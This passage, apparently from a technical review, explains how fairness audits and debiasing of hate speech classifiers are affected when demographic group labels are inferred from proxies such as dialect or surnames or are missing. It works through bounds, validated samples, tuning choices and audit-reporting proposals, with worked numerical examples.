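Weighting has an unusual advantage when a classifier sees only the text, because such a classifier must give identical texts the same verdict, whoever wrote them. If an auditor had the true probability that an author belongs to group B given everything the classifier reads, the covariance would be zero and weighting would give the correct flagging gap. In the dialect example with equal groups, that probability is 1 for dialect writers and one third for everyone else, and weighting gives the correct flagging rates of 20% and 10%. For false positive rates, the probabilities must be correct among harmless posts.

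No existing dialect model gives the probability that an author belongs to a demographic group. The Blodgett model outputs the share of a tweet's words that it assigns to a category, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of the people who wrote such tweets are Black. Names and locations give better probabilities, but people of different races who share a surname can still write differently. Differences like this can make weighting by probability less accurate than hard labels. In Pipal and colleagues' North Carolina data, both methods understated the racial gap in party registration, but weighting understated it more.

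### How much the data leave open

An auditor can calculate the range of gaps that fit the data without assuming anything about the errors in the inferred labels. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) works out this range for an auditor who has no dataset containing both the system's decisions and the protected attribute. Instead, the auditor has one dataset with the decisions and a proxy, such as surname and postcode, and another, usually a census, with the proxy and the attribute.

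Suppose 100 people have the same proxy value, 60 of them women and 40 men, and the classifier flagged 30 of the 100. Neither dataset shows how many of the flagged people are women. If all 30 are women, the classifier flagged 50% of the women and none of the men, so the gap (women minus men) is +50 points. If all 30 are men, it flagged 75% of the men and none of the women, so the gap is −75 points. The number of women flagged could also be anything in between.

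For any proxy value $z$, the possible share of people who are both in group $a$ and flagged lies between two limits:

$$\max\{0,\ P(a \mid z) + P(\text{flag} \mid z) - 1\} \;\le\; P(a, \text{flag} \mid z) \;\le\; \min\{P(a \mid z),\ P(\text{flag} \mid z)\}$$

The auditor adds up the lower and upper limits over all proxy values and divides by the size of each group. Kallus and colleagues prove that, with two groups, this gives the tightest possible range. More records of the same kind don't narrow it, because they still don't link group to decision. The paper also derives ranges for true positive and true negative rates, and the true negative ranges directly give the gap in false positive rates.

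Better proxies narrow the range of possible gaps between women's and men's flag rates. Suppose a proxy divides 200 people into two sets of 100, with 30 people flagged in the first and 10 in the second. If the first set is 60% women and the second 40%, women's flag rate could be anywhere from 40 points below men's to 40 points above. If the sets are 95% and 5% women, between 25 and 35 of the 100 women are flagged and between 5 and 15 of the 100 men, so women's rate is 10 to 30 points higher. The auditor then knows that women fare worse, although the size of the gap remains uncertain.

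In practice the ranges can be too wide to show whether a gap exists. Kallus and colleagues tested county, income, and both together as proxies for race in 14,903 mortgage applications. Every range included the true gap, but also included zero. Using income as well as county helped very little. The data had no surnames, so the test doesn't show how well BISG would have worked. In a second case, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, genetic information predicted race well enough to give much narrower ranges.

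Kallus and colleagues call any single estimate from such data "fundamentally spurious". This criticism is fair if the auditor has no grounds for an extra assumption, and it applies to most audits that use names. A wide range is still informative because it stops a company from presenting one favourable estimate as proof that its system is fair. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) extends the approach by computing the full set of joint distributions that fit the separate datasets, and reports that useful estimates are possible even when the datasets contradict each other.

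### What a small validated sample adds

An auditor can learn how decisions relate to true group membership by asking some of the people in the audit which group they belong to. The auditor should sample flagged and unflagged authors separately within each inferred group. The example below returns to the dialect case, with 1,000 harmless posts from each true group, one per author.

| Inferred group | Classifier's verdict | Posts | Share who say they belong to group B |
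|---|---|---|---|
| B | Flagged | 150 | 100% |
| B | Not flagged | 350 | 100% |
| A | Flagged | 150 | 33% |
| A | Not flagged | 1,350 | 33% |

Multiplying the last two columns gives 200 flagged and 800 unflagged posts from group B, a flag rate of 20%. That leaves 100 flagged and 900 unflagged posts from group A, a rate of 10%. The estimate is now correct, even though the proxy misses half of group B and its errors are strongly related to the flags.

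Surveying 100 authors in each of the four cells would give a margin of error of about 4.4 points on the gap, versus about 6.9 points for a survey of 400 random authors. Part of the improvement comes from surveying more flagged authors, which doesn't require inferred labels. As in any survey, uneven refusals would distort the result.

An auditor who can't ask people from every cell may have to use error rates from elsewhere. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) uses *quantification*, a family of methods that estimate how many people in a set belong to a group, without needing each person's label to be right. For example, if a proxy labels 80% of group B and 10% of group A as B, and it labels 45% of the flagged authors as B, the estimated share of B among those authors is (0.45 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 50%. The simple version of this calculation assumes that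 the proxy has the same error rates among flagged and unflagged people. That is false in the dialect example, where the calculation would again give a gap of 30 points instead of 10.

Recent work gives auditors more reason to check their own population. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) linked North Carolina voter records, which contain self-reported race, to insurance data. It tested BIFSG, a version of BISG that adds first names, in regressions that estimate racial disparities. Misclassification varied systematically with the racial composition and economic conditions of the ZIP code. Its theoretical analysis found that proxy labels pull estimated disparities towards the majority group, even when overall accuracy is high. Thresholding had the opposite effect in the mortgage data, so an auditor can't assume that inferred labels always understate disparities.

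*Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) examines what is lost when an auditor replaces each person's group probabilities with the single most likely group. It hides the race of 30,162 people in a standard income dataset, predicts it from other details such as occupation and family relationship, and compares both approaches with their recorded race. The paper presents this audit as a cautionary example and draws no conclusion from it about racial disparities in income.

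*Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) uses proxies to estimate and control two properties that concern the accuracy of a model's scores rather than gaps in error rates. A *multiaccurate* model's scores are right on average within every group, and a *multicalibrated* model's scores are also right on average among the members of each group who receive the same score. A model with either property can still have unequal false positive rates if the groups differ in how often they post hate speech, so an auditor interested in wrongful removals would have to measure those rates separately.

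## Whether debiasing can be trusted when group labels are inferred or absent

Unreliable group labels may lead an auditor to publish a wrong number, but a developer who debiases with them changes the classifier itself and usually needs labels again to check whether the change helped. Three studies from 2020 and 2021 tried to reduce dialect bias in hate speech classifiers, and all three relied at some point on the dialect model that Blodgett and colleagues built from tweets and census data.

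### Adversarial training on inferred dialect

Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, knew of no dataset with labels for both toxicity and African American English. They therefore ran the dialect model on the datasets from Founta's team and Davidson's earlier team, and labelled a tweet African American English if its score for that dialect was at least 80%. They first trained an encoder $h$ and a classifier $c$ in the ordinary way, then added adversarial training against the dialect label, with a different loss from Elazar and Goldberg's. In this second phase the encoder and classifier minimise

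$$\alpha\,L(c(h(x)),\, y) + (1-\alpha)\,L(\mathrm{adv}(h(x)),\, 0.5).$$

The second term is smallest when the adversary gives every tweet a 50% probability of being in the dialect, which is no better than chance. Xia and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.05, so this term has 19 times the weight of the first.

They measured false positives on two sets of tweets. The first contained the tweets in each test set that the dialect model labelled African American English and annotators considered harmless. The second contained 20,000 tweets sampled from the Black-aligned part of the dialect corpus, all of which they assumed to be harmless. The table shows how often the classifiers labelled these tweets offensive or abusive.

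| Training data | Tweets tested | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founta's team | Same dataset | 20.9% | 17.7% |
| Founta's team | Dialect corpus | 16.4% | 14.3% |
| Davidson's earlier team | Same dataset | 38.3% | 42.6% |
| Davidson's earlier team | Dialect corpus | 23.7% | 24.3% |

The method helped with the first dataset, though it lowered accuracy by about one point, and failed with the second. Xia and colleagues found that annotators had marked 97% of the African American English tweets in the second test set as toxic. That left only 49 harmless ones, so a rise of 4.3 points is about two tweets. But the 20,000 tweets from the dialect corpus showed no improvement either, so the small test set can't fully explain the failure. If a similar share of the dialect's training tweets are marked toxic, the classifier has hardly any harmless examples of the dialect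 to learn from.

Even the success is hard to interpret because Xia and colleagues report false positive rates only for African American English. If the new classifier also flags fewer harmless tweets by everyone else, the gap between the groups' rates may not have narrowed.

### Reweighting by word pairs

Mozafari, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2020), in *Hate Speech Detection and Racial Bias Mitigation in Social Media*, kept dialect labels out of training. They looked instead for pairs of adjacent words that occur mostly in one category, and gave each tweet $i$ an extra weight $\alpha_i$ to weaken the association. For word pair $j$ and category $c$, the quantity to reduce is the weighted share of tweets containing the pair that belong to the category:

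$$b_j^c = \frac{\sum_{i\,\text{with}\,j}(1+\alpha_i)\,\mathbb{1}[y_i = c]}{\sum_{i\,\text{with}\,j}(1+\alpha_i)}$$

If a pair appears in nine offensive tweets and one harmless tweet, its offensive share is 90%. Giving the harmless tweet a total weight of 9 lowers that share to 50%, so the pair no longer predicts the category. The researchers chose weights that minimise the sum of every pair's largest category share, with a penalty for extreme weights. They then trained BERT on the reweighted tweets.

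The researchers merged Waseem and Hovy's dataset with Waseem's later one. They then tested BERT by averaging the probability it gave to each category for 10,000 Black-aligned and 10,000 white-aligned tweets from the dialect corpus.

| Training data and category | Before (Black- / white-aligned) | Ratio | After (Black- / white-aligned) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem, racism | 4.9% / 0.5% | 10.6 | 2.8% / 0.7% | 3.7 |
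| Waseem, sexism | 16.2% / 5.5% | 2.9 | about 24% / 9.2% | 2.6 |
| Davidson's earlier team, hate | 5.8% / 2.6% | 2.2 | 4.3% / 3.1% | 1.4 |
| Davidson's earlier team, offensive | 36% / 14.3% | 2.5 | 19.3% / 10.6% | 1.8 |

All four ratios fell, but the ratio for sexism is misleading because the reweighted classifier rated both groups of tweets as more likely to be sexist, and the difference between them grew from about 11 points to about 14. A platform that acted on these scores would probably remove more Black-aligned tweets than before. F1 on ordinary test data also dropped, from 81 to 78 on the Waseem data and from 91 to 86 on the other dataset. Mozafari and colleagues conclude that substantial racial bias remains.

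### A check against self-reported race

Zhou and colleagues also had tweets by people who had stated their race, so they could test whether a classifier that treats the dialect better also treats Black authors better. They trained RoBERTa, a large language model, on 86,000 tweets from Founta's team and compared several automated methods. One method trained the classifier alongside a second model whose only input was the dialect scores, to discourage the classifier from relying on dialect. The others used no group labels and kept only a third of the training data. For example, the "hard" third consisted of tweets whose recorded category was given a low probability by a classifier during training.

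The first results column below gives the false positive rate on tweets whose most probable dialect was African American English. The other columns give the share of all tweets that were flagged in a sample of 12,000 written by survey participants.

| Training data or method | False positives, dialect | Flagged, Black authors | Flagged, white authors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% | 1.74 |
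| With a dialect-only model | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% | 1.67 |
| Random third | 16.7% | 13.2% | 8.3% | 1.60 |
| Hard third | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% | 1.84 |
| Relabelled tweets | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% | 1.53 |

Among the automated methods, the hard third produced the fewest false positives on the dialect. A developer with only dialect labels would have chosen it and could have reported a clear reduction in racial bias. But the share of tweets flagged fell proportionally more for white authors than for Black authors, so the ratio of the Black authors' share to the white authors' share rose from 1.74 to 1.84. The difference between the two shares stayed at about 5 percentage points.

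The last row covers an experiment in which Zhou and colleagues tried to correct the annotations. They used GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, to rewrite African American English tweets labeled toxic as white-aligned English. If a classifier classified the rewritten version as harmless, they relabeled the original as harmless. This changed the labels of 954 of 8,260 tweets (12%). Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and on average agreed with 84% of them.

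Relabelling did best on both measures, which suggests that biased annotations cause part of the problem. But the evidence is thin. Black participants made up about 9% of the survey, so the sample probably contains around 1,100 of their tweets, and relabelling removed roughly 22 flags. Training on a random third of the data, which isn't a debiasing method, lowered the ratio to 1.60. The researchers assumed that Black and white authors are equally likely to write toxic tweets, since nobody had annotated this sample. They also warn against using their translation method in practice, partly because GPT-3 had probably seen little African American English.

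### When training and testing use the same proxy

Xia and colleagues used the same dialect model to train the adversary and to select the test tweets. A good result therefore shows that the classifier treats the groups assigned by that model more equally, but the test can't reveal unfairness to people the model puts in the wrong group.

Suppose 1,000 harmless posts come from group A and 1,000 from group B, and half of group B's posts are in a dialect. The classifier also penalises a topic that group B often writes about in standard English. The proxy labels only the dialect posts as group B.

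| Posts | Number | Wrongly flagged before | Wrongly flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group B, in dialect | 500 | 30% | 13.3% |
| Group B, not in dialect | 500 | 20% | 20% |
| Group A | 1,000 | 10% | 10% |

The last two rows are the posts that the proxy labels A, and their combined false positive rate is 13.3%. Debiasing lowers the rate for dialect posts to 13.3% as well, so the measured gap is zero. The true rates are 16.7% for group B and 10% for group A. Debiasing reduced the true gap from 15 points to 6.7, but the developer would wrongly conclude that it had eliminated the gap.

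Testing with a second, unrelated proxy would be better, because its mistakes would be less likely to coincide with the first proxy's. Self-reported labels are better still, and collecting them costs less for testing than for training because a test needs far fewer people.

### How accurate the inferred labels need to be

In *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty*, Wang and Singh (2025) compared six debiasing methods, including reweighting, adversarial training and group-specific thresholds. They trained with inferred labels and tested with true ones. Two of their datasets were tables, one for predicting whether defendants reoffend and the other for predicting credit card defaults. In these, they flipped some of the recorded race or gender labels to simulate inference accuracy from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points.

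The third dataset contains tweets by 736 American politicians. The classifier predicts each politician's party, and three existing models inferred gender from the politicians' posts. The best model had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy for men and for women) of 76.5%, and all three did better on men. Wang and Singh measured fairness by comparing the two groups' rates of positive predictions and dividing the lower rate by the higher, so 1 means equal rates. A common rule of thumb treats a ratio below 0.8 as possible discrimination.

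| Training on the politicians' tweets | Fairness ratio |
|---|---|
| No debiasing | 0.52 |
| Best method with inferred gender | 0.733 |
| Best method with true gender | 0.939 |

Debiasing with inferred labels achieved about half the improvement that true labels did, and the result still fell short of 0.8. With labels at about 75% balanced accuracy, all six methods improved fairness on all three datasets, and predictive accuracy changed by no more than 2 points. Resampling and group-specific thresholds were the most sensitive to wrong labels. The least sensitive method adjusts the input features until their distributions are similar in both groups. Wang and Singh advise developers to use inferred labels only if they are at least 75% accurate.

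These are the most encouraging results for inferred labels, but the 75% rule may not hold for hate speech. In the simulations, the flipped labels had no connection with the outcome beyond group membership, whereas a dialect model's mistakes are related to what a hate speech classifier flags. The politicians' tweets are a more realistic test, but the test set has only about 147 people (a fifth of 736).

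The fairness measure is a form of demographic parity, so if female politicians belong to one party more often than male ones, a perfect classifier would get a poor score. The study has little on false positive rate gaps. It cites earlier work on ranking systems that advised against using inferred demographics unless they are very accurate.

### Choosing settings without group labels

Label-free methods avoid mistakes in inferred labels during training, but developers must still choose their settings, such as the weight that Just Train Twice gives to its error set. Developers usually try many combinations and keep the one that does best on a separate validation set. How they judge which is best depends on whether that set has group labels.

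| Strength of debiasing | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 92% | 58% |
| Medium | 90% | 70% |
| Strong | 80% | 61% |

In this invented example, a developer with group labels would choose medium, but a developer without them would see only the middle column and choose weak, which nearly switches the method off.

Liu and colleagues tuned three label-free methods, including their own, on average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy. They report that worst-group accuracy "plummet[s]" on two image datasets, one of birds and one of celebrities' faces. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) compared the best five settings for each method and found that worst-group accuracy varied less among them when the method used group information. A poor choice of settings therefore lowers worst-group accuracy less when group labels are available.

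*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023), which includes Civil Comments among its datasets, varied the share of validation examples with group labels. Every method improved as that share increased. When tuned on average accuracy alone, the paper's own label-free method did better than earlier ones, but worse than when it was tuned on the worst group.

A small labelled validation set may be enough to tune a debiasing method. Just Train Twice kept its high worst-group accuracy on both image datasets when Liu and colleagues cut the validation set to a tenth of its size, though it did worse on faces at a twentieth. But *ShakyPrepend* (2026) warns that worst-group results are unreliable when validation data are scarce, and that tuning on the overall loss is then often safer. The warning makes sense for small minorities. If the worst-served group has 50 validation posts and an accuracy of 80%, the 95%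 margin of error is about 11 points, so a developer could easily pick a setting that scored well by luck. For image data with four or more groups, *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) found that the average over the three worst groups was a better guide than the result for the single worst one.

Some researchers have tried to choose debiasing settings without any group labels. *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022) sorts validation images into clusters and treats the clusters as groups. This worked well on images, where the relevant groups often differ in background or texture, but clusters of text posts could just as easily reflect topics as demographic groups.

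For BLIND, Orgad and Belinkov tried 20 combinations of two settings and chose the most aggressive debiasing that kept at least 95% of the best accuracy. If the best classifier is 80% accurate, the floor is 76%. Applying this rule requires no group labels, but Orgad and Belinkov arrived at it after using group labels to measure how the settings affected bias on the two benchmarks. The rule might work less well on a dataset where stronger debiasing doesn't steadily reduce bias. They warn that BLIND could create false confidence, and encourage users to collect a small validation set with demographic labels.

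### An experiment that hid the labels

Even with labels, a single comparison of bias with and without debiasing can mislead, because training involves random choices that depend on a starting number called the *seed*. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of systems that predict students' performance, found that on one dataset changing the seed altered the measured bias at least as much as debiasing did. On another dataset, the seed's effect was about a tenth the size of the reported effects.

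*What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) compares the effect of the random seed with the effect of missing labels. It uses US census data, not text, and four prediction tasks, such as whether a person has a high income. Each simulated audit compares five candidates: an ordinary model, reweighting, two methods that create extra training examples by mixing existing ones, and group-specific thresholds for equalized odds. The audit then recommends the candidate that does best on a chosen fairness criterion.

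Tomar hid 20% to 100% of the race and sex labels and checked whether the recommendation changed. In some versions, a larger share of labels was missing for minorities than for the majority.

| Change to the audit | Recommendation changed |
|---|---|
| Some or all labels hidden | 37.3% |
| All labels kept, different seed | 53.8% |
| 20% of labels hidden at random | 20.1% |
| All labels hidden | 60.2% |
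| All labels hidden, identical models counted once | 43.7% |

Rerunning the audit changed its recommendation more often than hiding labels did. The experiment doesn't support the conclusion that a company can do without demographic data, though a company might cite it as evidence.

Tomar hid the labels only from the debiasing methods. The audit still used everyone's true race and sex to measure each candidate's fairness and select one. A developer with an unlabelled hate speech corpus can't do this, so the experiment doesn't test how to choose one without labels.

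The two main percentages also measure different things. Hiding labels kept the same people in the data, while a new seed also changed which people the audit sampled. Tomar acknowledges that reruns on a fixed sample would change the recommendation less often, and that some of the missing-label rates might then exceed the baseline.

With no labels at all, two of the four debiasing methods had no effect. Reweighting gave every example a weight of 1, and the method that mixes examples by group had no groups to work with. Both became identical to the ordinary model in all 560 combinations of task, data split and seed. In 42% of the decisions, these three tied for first place, and the audit picked the ordinary model because its name came first in the alphabet. Counting the three as one candidate lowers the rate of changed decisions from 60.2% to 43.7%, because switches between identical models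 no longer count as changes.

A recommendation that changes in more than half of reruns isn't a good standard of reliability. Many candidates were nearly tied, so some of these changes would make little practical difference. When Tomar counted only cases where each audit's choice was ahead by at least one percentage point, hiding labels changed the recommendation 18.1% of the time.

### Levelling down

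The experiment also shows that debiasing with labels can do harm. Equalized-odds thresholds narrowed the gap between groups defined by both race and sex by 8.7 points on average, but lowered overall accuracy by 13.3 points. Lawyers and philosophers call it *levelling down* when a policy achieves equality by making the better-off worse off without helping anyone else, but here accuracy for the worst-served group also fell by 13.3 points.

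When a classifier works better for one group than another, equalized odds encourages making it worse for the better-served group. Suppose a hate speech detector catches 90% of hateful posts by group A and 70% of those by group B, while wrongly flagging 10% of harmless posts from each. No threshold can raise group B's rate to 90% without more false positives, so the operator can equalise the rates by missing more of group A's hateful posts, which closes the gap without improving detection for group B.

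Part of the 13.3-point loss comes from Tomar's setup. Tomar optimized the thresholds for balanced accuracy, here the average of the true positive and true negative rates, but optimized the other candidates for plain accuracy. Measured by balanced accuracy, the loss was 5.7 points overall and 3.2 points for the worst-served group. Reweighting barely changed accuracy, but it narrowed the gap by only 0.4 points.

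An audit that reports only separate gaps for race and sex would miss harm to groups defined by both. In 94.2% of the cases where thresholds narrowed one of those gaps by at least a point, either the gap between combined groups widened or accuracy for the worst-served combined group fell. But the same thing happened in 55.0% of comparable cases when Tomar reran the ordinary model with another seed. Only 1.7% of the threshold cases kept accuracy within a point of the ordinary model's, and 61.7% of those showed the same harm, too close to 55.0% to establish a difference. An auditor who rejects large losses of accuracy would therefore rule out most of the harmful cases.

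### What an audit should disclose

Tomar proposes that every audit report state nine things:

1. Every method the audit could have recommended.
2. The rule for choosing between them, including how much accuracy it allows a method to lose and how it breaks ties.
3. Which methods made identical predictions.
4. How often the recommendation changes when the auditor repeats the audit with another seed and complete labels.
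5. How many group labels were available.
6. Whether labels were missing at random or more often for some groups.
7. Gaps between combined groups, such as Black women and white men, as well as gaps by race and by sex.
8. Accuracy for the worst-served group, next to overall accuracy.
9. Which group is worst served, and how often that changes between runs.

New York City law already requires some of this. Published audits of automated hiring tools there must compare selection rates by sex, by race and by combinations of the two, and include the number of people whose demographics are unknown. Tomar knows of no existing standard that covers the third, fourth or ninth item.

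Tomar argues that the list is easy to follow because it requires no demographic data that an institution doesn't already hold. That is true of the first three items, but the fourth requires complete labels, which Tomar had because the experiment only simulated missing ones. An organisation with partial labels could rerun its audit on the people it has labels for, but one with no labels could report neither the fourth item nor the last three. If it used inferred labels instead, readers would also need to know who had checked them against self-reports and how often they were wrong in each group, which none of the nine items covers.
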